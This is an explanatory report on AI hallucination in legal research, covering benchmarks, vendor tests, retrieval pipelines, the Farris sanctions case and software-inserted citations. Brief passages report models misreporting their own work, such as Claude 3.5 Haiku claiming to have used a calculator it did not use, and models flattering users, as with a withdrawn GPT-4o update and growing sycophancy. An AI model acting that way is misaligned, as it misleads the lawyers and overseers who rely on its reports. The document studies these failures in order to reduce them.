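OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.1 several times since that experiment. Newer results are easier to interpret if they separate the share of questions a model answers correctly (accuracy), answers incorrectly (error rate) and declines to answer (abstention rate). A developer can reduce errors by improving a model's knowledge or by making it decline more often, and these have different effects on a professional tool.

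Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that distinguishes these outcomes. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs it. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers the score.

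Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate". In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, this is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully right, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. A rate of 69 per cent does not mean that 69 per cent of all the model's answers are false.

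The published figures are enough to work out the share of wrong answers for some models. The table shows the results, with small rounding errors.

| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first version | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

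Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, but about a quarter of its definite answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer correctly and declines to answer far more often, so only about one in fourteen of its definite answers is wrong. On these figures, Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true when staff are brainstorming search terms, but not when they are preparing a court filing.

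The same trade-off appeared in spring 2026, when GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model but ranked third by net score, according to Artificial Analysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro got no more questions right, but its net score was 13 points higher because it got at most 23 per cent wrong.

A low hallucination rate by itself can be misleading too. In the first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined to answer nearly all the rest. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in v1.1, at 4 per cent, but it was not among the top three by net score, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right.

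The best models have still improved quickly. In late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis then removed the questions that had become too easy. This lowered most scores, but Gemini 4 Carbon still reached 54. The company keeps most of its questions private, and models score almost the same on these as on the public ones, so developers don't seem to have improved their scores just by training on the public questions.

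Claude Opus 5.5 came second in v1.1 with a net score of 48. Its accuracy was no higher than 66 per cent, so it got at most about 18 per cent of the questions wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) points out that even 54 is far from consistent reliability on a scale that runs to 100. These figures don't translate directly into a fabrication rate for case law, because a model has to get all of a citation's several arbitrary details right.

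There is evidence that new models have almost stopped fabricating academic references. UA.News' *Новые ИИ-модели почти перестали выдумывать академические ссылки* relays a report in *Nature* about a retest of 50 well-known flaws in language models. The researchers gave 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 the prompts that had exposed each flaw in earlier studies. The newer models rarely or never attributed information to nonexistent academic sources.

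This is a good reason not to apply the old rates for academic citations to a new model. But the retest appeared in a blog post without peer review, and developers could have trained their models on the published prompts. The retest also doesn't show how the models handle a request for an obscure appeals decision. One flaw, the tendency to endorse a user's preferences, grew stronger, which is a particular risk for lawyers who write to a model as advocates. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, warned that invented references in papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

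### What the developers' own tests measure

Developers publish a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI measured how often a model's response contained any error and how often it repeated the reported error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the text of the card doesn't give the rates.

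OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The selection may also favour newer models. If a test contains only questions that an old model got wrong, a new model with the same error rate but different gaps in its knowledge will appear to have improved. The result is encouraging, but a law firm can't use it to predict how many invented cases it will see.

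OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which the error rate fell from 12.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2 per cent for Astra. The Next Web (2026) reported the lower figure as Astra's hallucination rate. But OpenAI lists the benchmark under alignment, where the text describes a test of misleading claims about the model's own capabilities. The 4.2 per cent therefore does not seem to measure invented facts or citations, and it would be a mistake to use it in the 40-citation formula.

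The error rate also depends on whether claims or whole responses are counted. Aigazine summarises OpenAI's tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, in which 0.8 per cent of claims were incorrect but 5.8 per cent of responses contained at least one major error. GPT-5.1 Thinking was worse than GPT-5 Thinking on both measures. Because the tests covered general ChatGPT conversations, this is separate evidence that a newer model can be less accurate than the one it replaces.

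According to CCStartup (2026), Anthropic counted correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions separately when it tested Claude Opus 4.7. It also distinguished factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, in which a model invents the contents of a file or claims to have a tool it lacks. An operator whose product works from documents needs both rates, because a model that rarely invents facts when answering from memory could still invent what a document contains.

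### What training can change

Developers control the pretraining data. If they included more court decisions, or more text about each one, the model would recall more cases, and fewer would appear only once in the data. But it still couldn't recall decisions published after its training ended. Training on legal text doesn't guarantee accurate recall either. SaulLM-54B had such training but recalled few of the right cases in LegalCiteBench.

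Developers also decide what to reward after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question many times, the developer's software scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scoring penalises errors, as OpenAI proposes for public tests, training should make the model decline more often on questions it usually gets wrong. An operator can write the same preference into a prompt, but that doesn't give the model thousands of corrections on questions with known answers.

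Rewards can also have effects the developer didn't intend. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the company said it had given too much weight to immediate user feedback such as thumbs-up ratings.

Infobae reports that on 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the default model in free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. In OpenAI's tests, the new version did worse than the 7 October version on all six measures of factual error, though it still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. On OpenAI's health questions, answers became 12 per cent shorter on average, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100.

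*Phare* similarly found that prompts for short answers made many models worse at rejecting false stories. But OpenAI may have changed other things in the update, so brevity may not have caused the extra errors. The comparison still shows that a model can become less accurate within three weeks while keeping the same name. A firm whose staff use free ChatGPT can't control such a change. An operator that builds its own tool can often request a dated version, such as the gpt-5-2025-08-07 that Liu and colleagues used in another test, and repeat its trial before moving to a new one.

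Developers can also train a model to use tools, which includes deciding when to search, writing a good query and relying on the results. On Google DeepMind's (2025) FACTS tests, Gemini 3 Pro made 55 per cent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions where the models could search, and 35 per cent fewer on questions they had to answer from memory. The two models differ in many ways, so tool training may not account for the whole difference.

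The developer also decides whether search is on by default in a consumer chatbot. The operator decides this for a tool built on the model, but the model's training still largely determines how well it uses what the operator connects.

These results all compare finished products, rather than two models trained identically except that one was rewarded for abstaining. Buyers can use them to choose a model, but can't tell from them how much fabrication any one training method prevents.

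### Written rules about honesty

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which prefers admitted uncertainty to confident error, has a counterpart in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three parts of honesty that Anthropic tests to assess adherence to the constitution. Truthfulness means asserting only what the model believes to be true. Calibration means expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. Non-deception means not creating false impressions.

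Calibration matters most for invented citations. A model with no internal sign that Varghese is fictional could cite it without breaking the rules on truthfulness or deception. MASK, another test that Anthropic reports, measures whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or system prompt pushes it to, so a model could pass by maintaining that a fabricated case is real.

A developer's rule has an advantage over an operator's instruction because the developer can train the model on it. OpenAI states in the Astra system card that it teaches its models to understand the *Model Spec* through a large and varied set of examples. Such training can make a model act on its uncertainty more reliably, but a rule about honesty, like a prompt instruction, doesn't supply missing facts. GPT-5.1 came out in the same year as that edition of the *Model Spec* and still fabricated 6.57 per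 cent of its case citations. It might have fabricated more without the rule, but the rule didn't make its citations reliable.

Training for honesty should work better when the relevant evidence is in the conversation. In one test, OpenAI gave models a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool was unavailable, and recorded how often the final answer failed to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The evidence that the tool was unavailable was in the conversation, so neither model had to judge the quality of its own memory. In a legal tool, this improvement reduces the risk that a user will mistake an answer from memory for the result of a database search. OpenAI's text gives this ratio but not the failure rates, so the software check on searches is still necessary.

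### The case for blaming the operator

One could argue that an operator who offers lawyers a model with no sources attached is responsible for the cases it invents, rather than the developer. A language model is not a case-law database, and Anthropic's system prompt once told Claude to warn users that it might hallucinate citations.

A 40-citation brief would need a model that produces no more than one false citation in 780, and no model in the Princeton experiment came close. Even Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 5 per cent of the questions in AA-Omniscience wrong. An operator who knows that users will file the output in court can't solve the problem by choosing a better model and leaving it to answer from memory. Sources are available, and the operator is responsible for connecting the model to them.

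But developers still bear some responsibility. When Schwartz used ChatGPT directly, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, so it was OpenAI that decided to offer the model without sources. The same is true when anyone drafts a court paper in free ChatGPT. Providing sources doesn't prevent every error either, since Pfefferkorn's cases include filings prepared with AI products from Westlaw and Lexis. Only the developer can train a model to decline to answer when the sources are inadequate, or to report that a search failed.

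In a professional tool, the operator is mostly responsible for citations to cases that don't exist, because a database lookup would catch them. The developer bears more of the responsibility when a model has the right document and misreports it, or claims a search that never happened. An operator with a good database should give less weight to how much a model remembers and more to how often it is wrong when it answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues caution that a model with little knowledge of its own can still give worse answers in practice. The operator should therefore compare models on real questions from its own users, with the database connected.

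## Grounding answers in retrieved documents

A model connected to a database does not have to rebuild citations from memory, and an invented case such as Varghese has no record to retrieve. But the software can fail to find the right text, or the model can misuse the text it is given.

### One question, step by step

In a case called Arturo D., California courts allowed police to make a limited search of a car without a warrant to find the driver's identification when the driver couldn't produce any. A later decision, People v. Lopez, overturned that rule. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report in *Hallucination-Free?* that Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, presented Arturo D. as still valid and cited Lopez in support. Several steps in the tool could have produced that answer, and nobody outside the company can tell which one did.

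Before anyone asks a question, the operator's software splits every decision into pieces and builds an index of them. For each piece, it usually stores an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In *CanLegalRAGBench*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) tried pieces of 1,024 to 8,192 characters on Canadian case law and found that larger ones generally worked better, because they keep more of the context.

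Two failures can begin here. Lopez may be missing from the library, in which case no later step can find it. Or it may be split in the wrong place. A decision that overturns a rule usually describes the rule first, so if the split falls between the description and the ruling, the index will contain a piece of Lopez that reads like a plain statement of the old law.

The software then searches the index for pieces that resemble the question. A keyword search looks for the same words, while an embedding search looks for similar numbers and can match "car" with "vehicle". In the Canadian test, the first ten results contained on average 19 per cent of the decisions in the answer key with a keyword search and 46 per cent with the best embedding set-up. These figures somewhat understate how well the search works, because several decisions can answer the same question and legal experts judged some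 results outside the answer key relevant.

Other results really were wrong. One test question came from a person whose former partner kept entering their home even after the police got involved. Two of the set-ups returned a murder case in which police had entered the accused's home. The words matched, but the parties' roles were reversed and the legal issue was different.

The system then ranks the candidates, sometimes using a second model that reads the question alongside each one. A close match in wording is a poor guide to legal authority. Arturo D. and Lopez discuss the same kind of search in much the same terms, and so may decisions from other states that don't bind a California court. An operator can filter by jurisdiction if the records include it. Overruled cases are harder to filter, even though legal publishers flag them. A red flag on Westlaw means that a case is no longer good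 law on at least one point, so removing every flagged case would also discard points that still stand.

The software now puts the top passages into the model's prompt with the question. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) used ten passages of 600 tokens each, because the smallest model in their test could handle only 8,192 tokens in total. Many models accept far more text, but every system has a cut-off. If the paragraph that overturns Arturo D. ranks just below the cut-off, it never reaches the model.

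The model then writes the answer. It can copy from the passages, misread them or use what it learned from its training data, which may include years of documents that state the old California rule. Das and colleagues tested this on questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. When GPT-4o answered from passages found by keyword search, those passages supported 92.4 per cent of its claims. Another 4.7 per cent were correct but not in the passages, so they probably came from training. The remaining 2.9 per cent were wrong and not in the passages.

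Answers supported by the passages could still be wrong. Only 54.3 per cent of GPT-4o's claims matched the reference answers approved by a legal expert. Most of the rest repeated material from the passages that wasn't in the reference answers. Some of this must be harmless extra detail, which the scoring counts as an error, but a claim can also accurately repeat a passage that doesn't answer the question. Results were worse on Luxembourg civil law in French, where 17.9 per cent of the claims by a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, were wrong and had no basis in the passages.

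Finally, the system attaches citations. The model may mark its source as it writes each sentence, or software may look for a matching source afterwards. Because Lopez discusses the old rule on identification searches, such software could easily attach it to a sentence that Lopez contradicts.

### The Stanford test of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and his colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested how often commercial tools make such errors. The legal publisher LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

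The researchers tested three products. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, which like Westlaw is owned by Thomson Reuters, searches only guidance that the company's own lawyers wrote. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents.

They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick questions the tools were known to fail:

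- 80 were general research questions, some of them from practice material for the bar exam.
- 70 depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 rested on a false premise. In one, the user wants a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

The researchers graded every response by hand. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. One of their examples of a hallucination is a response that correctly states that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Refusals and correct answers without a citation counted as incomplete. A second grader, who hadn't seen the first grades, agreed with them on 85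 per cent of a sample of 48 responses.

| Tool | Accurate, with a valid source | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 per cent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore seems to help, but the comparison may overstate how much. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discouraged it from declining to answer.

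Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI because it gave complete answers to few questions. Of its complete answers, 46 per cent contained hallucinations, compared with 44 per cent for Westlaw and 21 per cent for Lexis+ AI.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, which left more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been 350 words long, with the same rate of errors per word, about 26 per cent of them would have contained an error. On this rough estimate, length accounts for about half of the gap between the two products.

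These rates are not comparable with Liu and colleagues' fabrication rates, which are percentages of citations. The Stanford figure is the percentage of answers that contain any false statement or unsupported citation, so a tool could score 33 per cent on that test without inventing any cases.

Most of the published examples are misreadings of real documents. Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognising the property rights of players in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the game's company. In other answers, the tool gave the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real case by a different judge.

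All three tools display the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare the documents with each faulty answer and judge what contributed to the error, which could have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The answer used a source that did not apply, such as an overruled case | 38% | 23% | 34% |
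| The model misread or reasoned badly from its sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI had more trouble finding sources, while Westlaw had more trouble reading them, so improving only the search would help a tool like Lexis+ AI much more than one like Westlaw. The percentages are rough because Lexis+ AI hallucinated on only about 35 questions and the tools did not show exactly which passages the model had received.

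The low figures in the last row are encouraging. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw usually corrected false premises in users' questions, probably because the retrieved law contradicted those premises. Ask Practical Law AI mostly declined to answer such questions.

### The dispute over the products

The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. This was a serious gap, because testing a product that searches practice guidance doesn't show how well retrieval works on case law. Magesh and colleagues say Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and provided it only after the first results came out. They tested it in late May 2024 and added the results. They also defend treating Ask Practical Law AI as a Westlaw product, noting that Thomson Reuters offers it on the Westlaw platform and that several law schools describe it that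 way.

The addition made Thomson Reuters look worse. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the university's announcement of the results, gives Westlaw's rate as more than 34 per cent, slightly above the 33 per cent in the published article.

The publishers and the researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis promised that its linked citations would lead to real documents. The case linked in the Wilgarten answer exists, so the answer meets that standard. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet it by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*. Their broader definition is more useful to a lawyer, who needs the source to support the point. But they acknowledge that it also counts against a tool for citing an overruled case that might have given the lawyer a useful start.

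The researchers chose difficult questions on purpose and don't claim that 17 or 33 per cent of everyday answers are wrong. The tools have also changed since spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second generation of its product soon after the test and said "our promise is not perfection". Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about the study because it appears to describe older versions. The old percentages aren't a sound basis for choosing between today's products, but the same types of error can still occur in any system built from the same steps.

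### *United States v. Farris*

Such errors also appeared in work done with a more recent tool, Westlaw's AI platform CoCounsel. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with two briefs that the lawyer Steven Howe had drafted with CoCounsel. The court had appointed Howe at public expense to represent a man who had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing against the longer sentence he received for leading others in the offence.

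The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they read the briefs, they found three quotations that do not appear in the cited sources. One supposedly came from the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, and the others from two of the court's own decisions, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. All three sources are real. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so they ruled out a mix-up between cases.

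The briefs also misstated what both cases had decided. Howe's main brief said the court in *Washington* had reversed a longer sentence for a leading role, when the court had upheld one. The court in *Anthony* did set aside such an increase, but only because of how the trial court had counted the participants. Howe's brief claimed there was no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, when the defendant had conceded doing so.

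On 23 February 2026, the court ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain how he had written the briefs. He replied that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft. He had then worked in the same file for six hours, and had followed the same process for the reply brief. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he had not used it for an appeal before. He admitted that the AI had produced the false quotations and that he hadn't properly checked the draft.

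In its opinion of 3 April, the court gave Howe credit for his candour and for a 40-year career without discipline, but it still refused to pay him for the appeal and removed him from the case. It also referred the matter to its chief judge for possible disciplinary proceedings and sent the opinion to the trial court and the Kentucky bar. Another lawyer had to write new briefs, which delayed the client's appeal. The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe, and it cited Magesh and colleagues when it warned about tools from trusted suppliers.

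The opinion doesn't establish which part of CoCounsel failed. The drafting feature may have used only the uploaded trial documents, leaving the model to generate the case law from its training. It may have searched for *Washington* and *Anthony* but retrieved passages that left out the outcome. Or the model may have received both decisions in full and misreported them. Each problem needs a different fix, and to tell which one occurred, an operator would need a log of what the tool retrieved and passed to the model.

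### Separating the search from the writing

Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues could make that separation because they built their own systems and saw what happened at each step. CanLegalRAGBench has 532 questions about Canadian law. A language model wrote the questions from real court decisions, in the style of either a lawyer or a member of the public. Law students and a paralegal supplied the reference answers.

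The researchers first let each system search for its own documents. Then they restricted the search to the decisions in the answer key, to see how the model would perform if the search never returned an irrelevant case. A second language model split each answer into claims and judged whether the retrieved text supported each one and whether it matched the reference answer.

| Model writing the answer | Claims the text supports, own search | Claims the text supports, right decisions supplied | Claims matching the reference, own search | Claims matching the reference, right decisions supplied |
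|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74% | 80% | 49% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 71% | 75% | 42% | 58% |

Better search brought the answers 14 to 16 points closer to the experts' answers. It did far less to reduce claims that the sources did not support. Even when the models were given the right decisions, at least one in five of their claims was not supported by those decisions.

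The researchers examined 25 of these unsupported claims from answers Gemini gave after doing its own searches, and judged about 40 per cent to be hallucinations. The rest were reasonable conclusions that the automatic judge had failed to connect to the text. In a similar sample from Gemma, which had been given the right decisions, 58 per cent were hallucinations, including misapplied legal tests and a confusion of "shall not" with "may not".

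Applied to the table, these shares suggest that about 9 per cent of all Gemini's claims and 12 per cent of Gemma's were hallucinated. The samples are small, so both estimates could be well off. The researchers themselves give a range of 8 to 29 per cent, whose upper end assumes that every unsupported claim is a hallucination. (Their abstract describes this range as the share of unsupported claims, but their results put that share at 20 to 29 per cent.)

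The models are small or inexpensive, so a leading model might stay closer to its documents. The task is also easier than real research in one respect, because the collection contains only 588 decisions. The researchers largely ignored two common causes of error in the Stanford test, which were relying on decisions that are no longer good law and relying on decisions from courts without authority over the question. The results therefore don't give an error rate for Lexis or Westlaw, but they show that perfect search would not be enough for these models.

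### Whether the source produced the sentence

A reader who sees a citation after a sentence tends to assume that the tool read the source and then wrote the sentence. This means assuming both that the source supports the sentence, so a reader who opens it will find the point there, and that the source caused the sentence, so the model would have written something else without it. Researchers call this causal relation citation faithfulness, and a citation can lack it even when the source supports the sentence.

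In one of the Stanford examples, the answer doesn't seem to have come from the documents it cited. Ask Practical Law AI stated that courts assess abortion regulations by the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. It cited three articles that all discuss that change, including one with the phrase "Overturning of Roe" in its title. A model that had built its answer from these articles would probably have mentioned the change. The old rule more likely came from training data, where it appears in decades of text, though the researchers couldn't look inside the model to confirm this.

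Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool wrote its answer first and added citations in a second pass, because it sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. In an answer about the powers of courts of equity, one sentence had no citation, but its wording appeared in a Missouri decision listed among the search results below. The state's supreme court had overruled that decision on the same point. If the second pass leaves out cases that Westlaw has red-flagged, the statements most likely to be wrong will have no source for the lawyer to open. Thomson Reuters has not published the tool's design, so this explanation is an inference from its behaviour.

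Academic references are another place to check whether models answer from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the full details of 931 papers. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 of them, nearly all famous, and still got 85 per cent of the details right. When a model did search, the researchers could not tell whether it had copied a detail from a page or remembered it, because the companies' interfaces don't show this. A link beside such a reference therefore shows only that the model visited the page, and the details may still have come from memory.

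All three models did worse on papers from 2025 and 2026 than on famous older ones, with 65 per cent of details correct against 93 per cent. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as evidence that models rely on memory even when they can search. But new papers are also harder to find online, as the researchers acknowledge, so the gap must partly reflect weaker search results.

A lawyer who opens a case and confirms that it states the rule can cite the case for that rule, however the tool arrived at its answer. Whether the answer came from the retrieved documents still matters to the tool's operator, because it affects later answers. A model that writes from memory will go on stating an old rule after the database has been updated. If software then looks for a source to match the model's sentence, it will tend to find cases that agree with the sentence and miss those that disagree.

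An operator can test whether a retrieved passage produced an answer by changing the passage in a test copy of the database, for example from a two-year time limit to a three-year one. If the tool still answers "two years" and cites the altered passage, the passage did not produce the answer. The model's own explanation is not a substitute for this test because it can be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, claimed to have used a calculator when it had not.

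### Letting software write the reference

A model that has found the right record can still copy it incorrectly. Software can do the copying instead, because this requires no judgement about meaning. The model chooses a source and returns only its identifier, such as a database number, and the software fetches the record and inserts the details.

Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, built such a system for DBLP, a database of more than six million computer-science publications. A researcher can write a request as loose as "Devlin paper from 2018". The model searches DBLP, picks a record and passes its key to the software, which downloads the entry directly from the database. At the end, the software writes all the entries to a file and returns only the file's location to the model. The model sees the search results but has no chance to retype the final entries.

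The key is a string of characters that the model could get wrong, so Szeider has the model pass it on as soon as it finds the paper, while the key is still recent in the conversation. If the key doesn't exist, the model gets an error message and can try again.

He tested the design on 104 vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and repeated the experiment three times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one condition the model had only web search, and in another it could search DBLP but wrote the entries itself.

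| Result | Web search only | DBLP search, model writes the entry | DBLP search, software inserts the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, all details correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details missing | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| List of authors cut short | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

When the model had only web search, its false details were plausible. For example, it changed the unfamiliar name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers it couldn't find. These errors disappeared once the model could search DBLP, even when it still wrote the entries itself. In this experiment, the software helped by supplying the details that the model had left out.

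The two zeros in the last row, however, offer different levels of assurance. When the model wrote the entry, Szeider saw no false details in about 300 attempts, but a few could still occur in thousands. If the software copies the entry instead, the model can't introduce false details, although DBLP's own mistakes will remain.

The wrong-paper rate hardly changed between the three conditions. Szeider attributes these errors to descriptions that fit several papers, and expects that a model that could ask the user a question would make fewer. He drew all 104 papers from DBLP, so the test doesn't show what happens when a paper is missing from the database. A model might then pick the closest match.

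Rao and Callison-Burch gave their models clearer requests that included the paper's title and first author. The models got 83.6 per cent of the details right, but only 50.9 per cent of the references were correct in every detail. Most errors were omissions. Invented details made up 1.8 per cent of the total, and details taken from another work made up 1.0 per cent.

To improve on this, the researchers fetched an official record for each paper and asked the model to revise its first version using that record. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3 per cent, and the revision made only 0.8 per cent of the previously correct details wrong. Unlike Szeider's software, this method leaves the final wording to the model.

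Two features of the experiment probably inflated the result. The lookup started from the web address or identifier in the researchers' list, so the model did not have to find the right paper. Much of the answer key also came from the lookup tool, which gave the tool's records an advantage in the scoring. In another version, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the identifier themselves, as they would in real use, and about 70 per cent of their references were fully correct.

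An official record was little help when the model had described the wrong paper altogether. Only two of 14 such references became fully correct after revision, compared with 58 per cent of references with one or two isolated errors.

### What this would do for a legal brief

The design should carry over to case law, which neither experiment involved, because legal databases also give each decision its own record. The operator's software would accept only identifiers that the search had returned in the same session and would block any case name or reference that the model typed itself. The same rule would stop a research agent from inventing web addresses.

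The software could handle quotations the same way. The model would return a passage number, and the software would copy the words from the decision and add the page from the record. The software would also have to reject any other quotation marks in the draft. The table applies this approach to the errors that Liu et al. and Elrod found in court papers, and to the choice of an unsuitable case.

| Error | Model copies details from retrieved text | Software inserts the reference | Software also inserts quotations and page numbers |
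|---|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | Less likely | Removed | Removed |
| Name and reference from different cases | Less likely | Removed | Removed |
| Wrong pincite | Possible | Possible | Removed, if the database marks page breaks |
| Invented quotation | Possible | Possible | Removed |
| Real case that does not support the point | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Unsuitable case, such as an overruled one | Possible | Possible | Possible, unless the software checks its status |
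| Invented fact without a citation | Possible | Possible | Possible |

In *Farris*, having software insert the references would have changed little, since the cases were real, but having it insert the quotations would have removed all three false ones. The model could still have written, in its own words, that the court in *Washington* reversed the sentence it actually upheld, and the software would have added a correct reference to the decision.

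The design also can't determine which of two similar cases the lawyer needs. In the Flycatcher suit, Feldman defended his citation with an unrelated Himmelstein case. If a model had chosen that case, the software would have inserted its volume and page number correctly, even though the lawyer needed a different case.

Correct citation details would sometimes expose a bad choice of case. The brief in the Kansas patent suit gave the wrong court and year for AVM Technologies v. Intel, and software would have inserted the real ones. A lawyer who expected a recent appeals decision and saw an older one from a trial court might have stopped to read it.

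More often, correct citation details would remove a sign that something is wrong. Avianca's lawyers became suspicious of the Mata brief because they couldn't find one of the cases it cited. If every reference leads to a real decision, a reader can find an error only by comparing the decision with the sentence that cites it.

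## Checking citations with software

Software can do part of that comparison on any finished draft, whether a person or a model wrote it. A full check of a legal citation covers six questions, listed roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Question | Data needed | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | An index of case citations | A plain lookup |
| Do the name and the number belong together? | The same index, with case names | A lookup that tolerates abbreviations |
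| Does the quotation appear in the source? | The full text of the decision | A text search |
| Is the pincite right? | The full text with the printed page breaks | A text search if there is a quotation, otherwise a model or a person |
| Does the source support the claim? | The full text | A model or a person |
| Is the case still good law? | Later decisions that mention it, and how each one treated it | A lookup in a specialised index, then a person |

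The first lookup takes little effort, because Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, offers a citation lookup service that other software can call. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the service covers 18,119,492 citations and can pick out every case citation in a block of text, so an operator can send it whole passages of a brief. If a lookup fails, Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* recommends trying several different searches, because the citation may only contain a typing error.

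Software that compares case names can reject real citations because lawyers abbreviate the names. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a journalist tested a checker that uses CourtListener's lookup. It caught the citations he had made up. It also rejected some real ones, including a *Detroit Free Press* case, because the abbreviated name in his brief didn't match the name in the database.

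A search for a quotation has to allow for the square brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark changes. Even then, some differences are hard to classify. Liu and colleagues' test of citation checkers did not penalise a program whether or not it flagged small differences such as "fact checking" for "factchecking".

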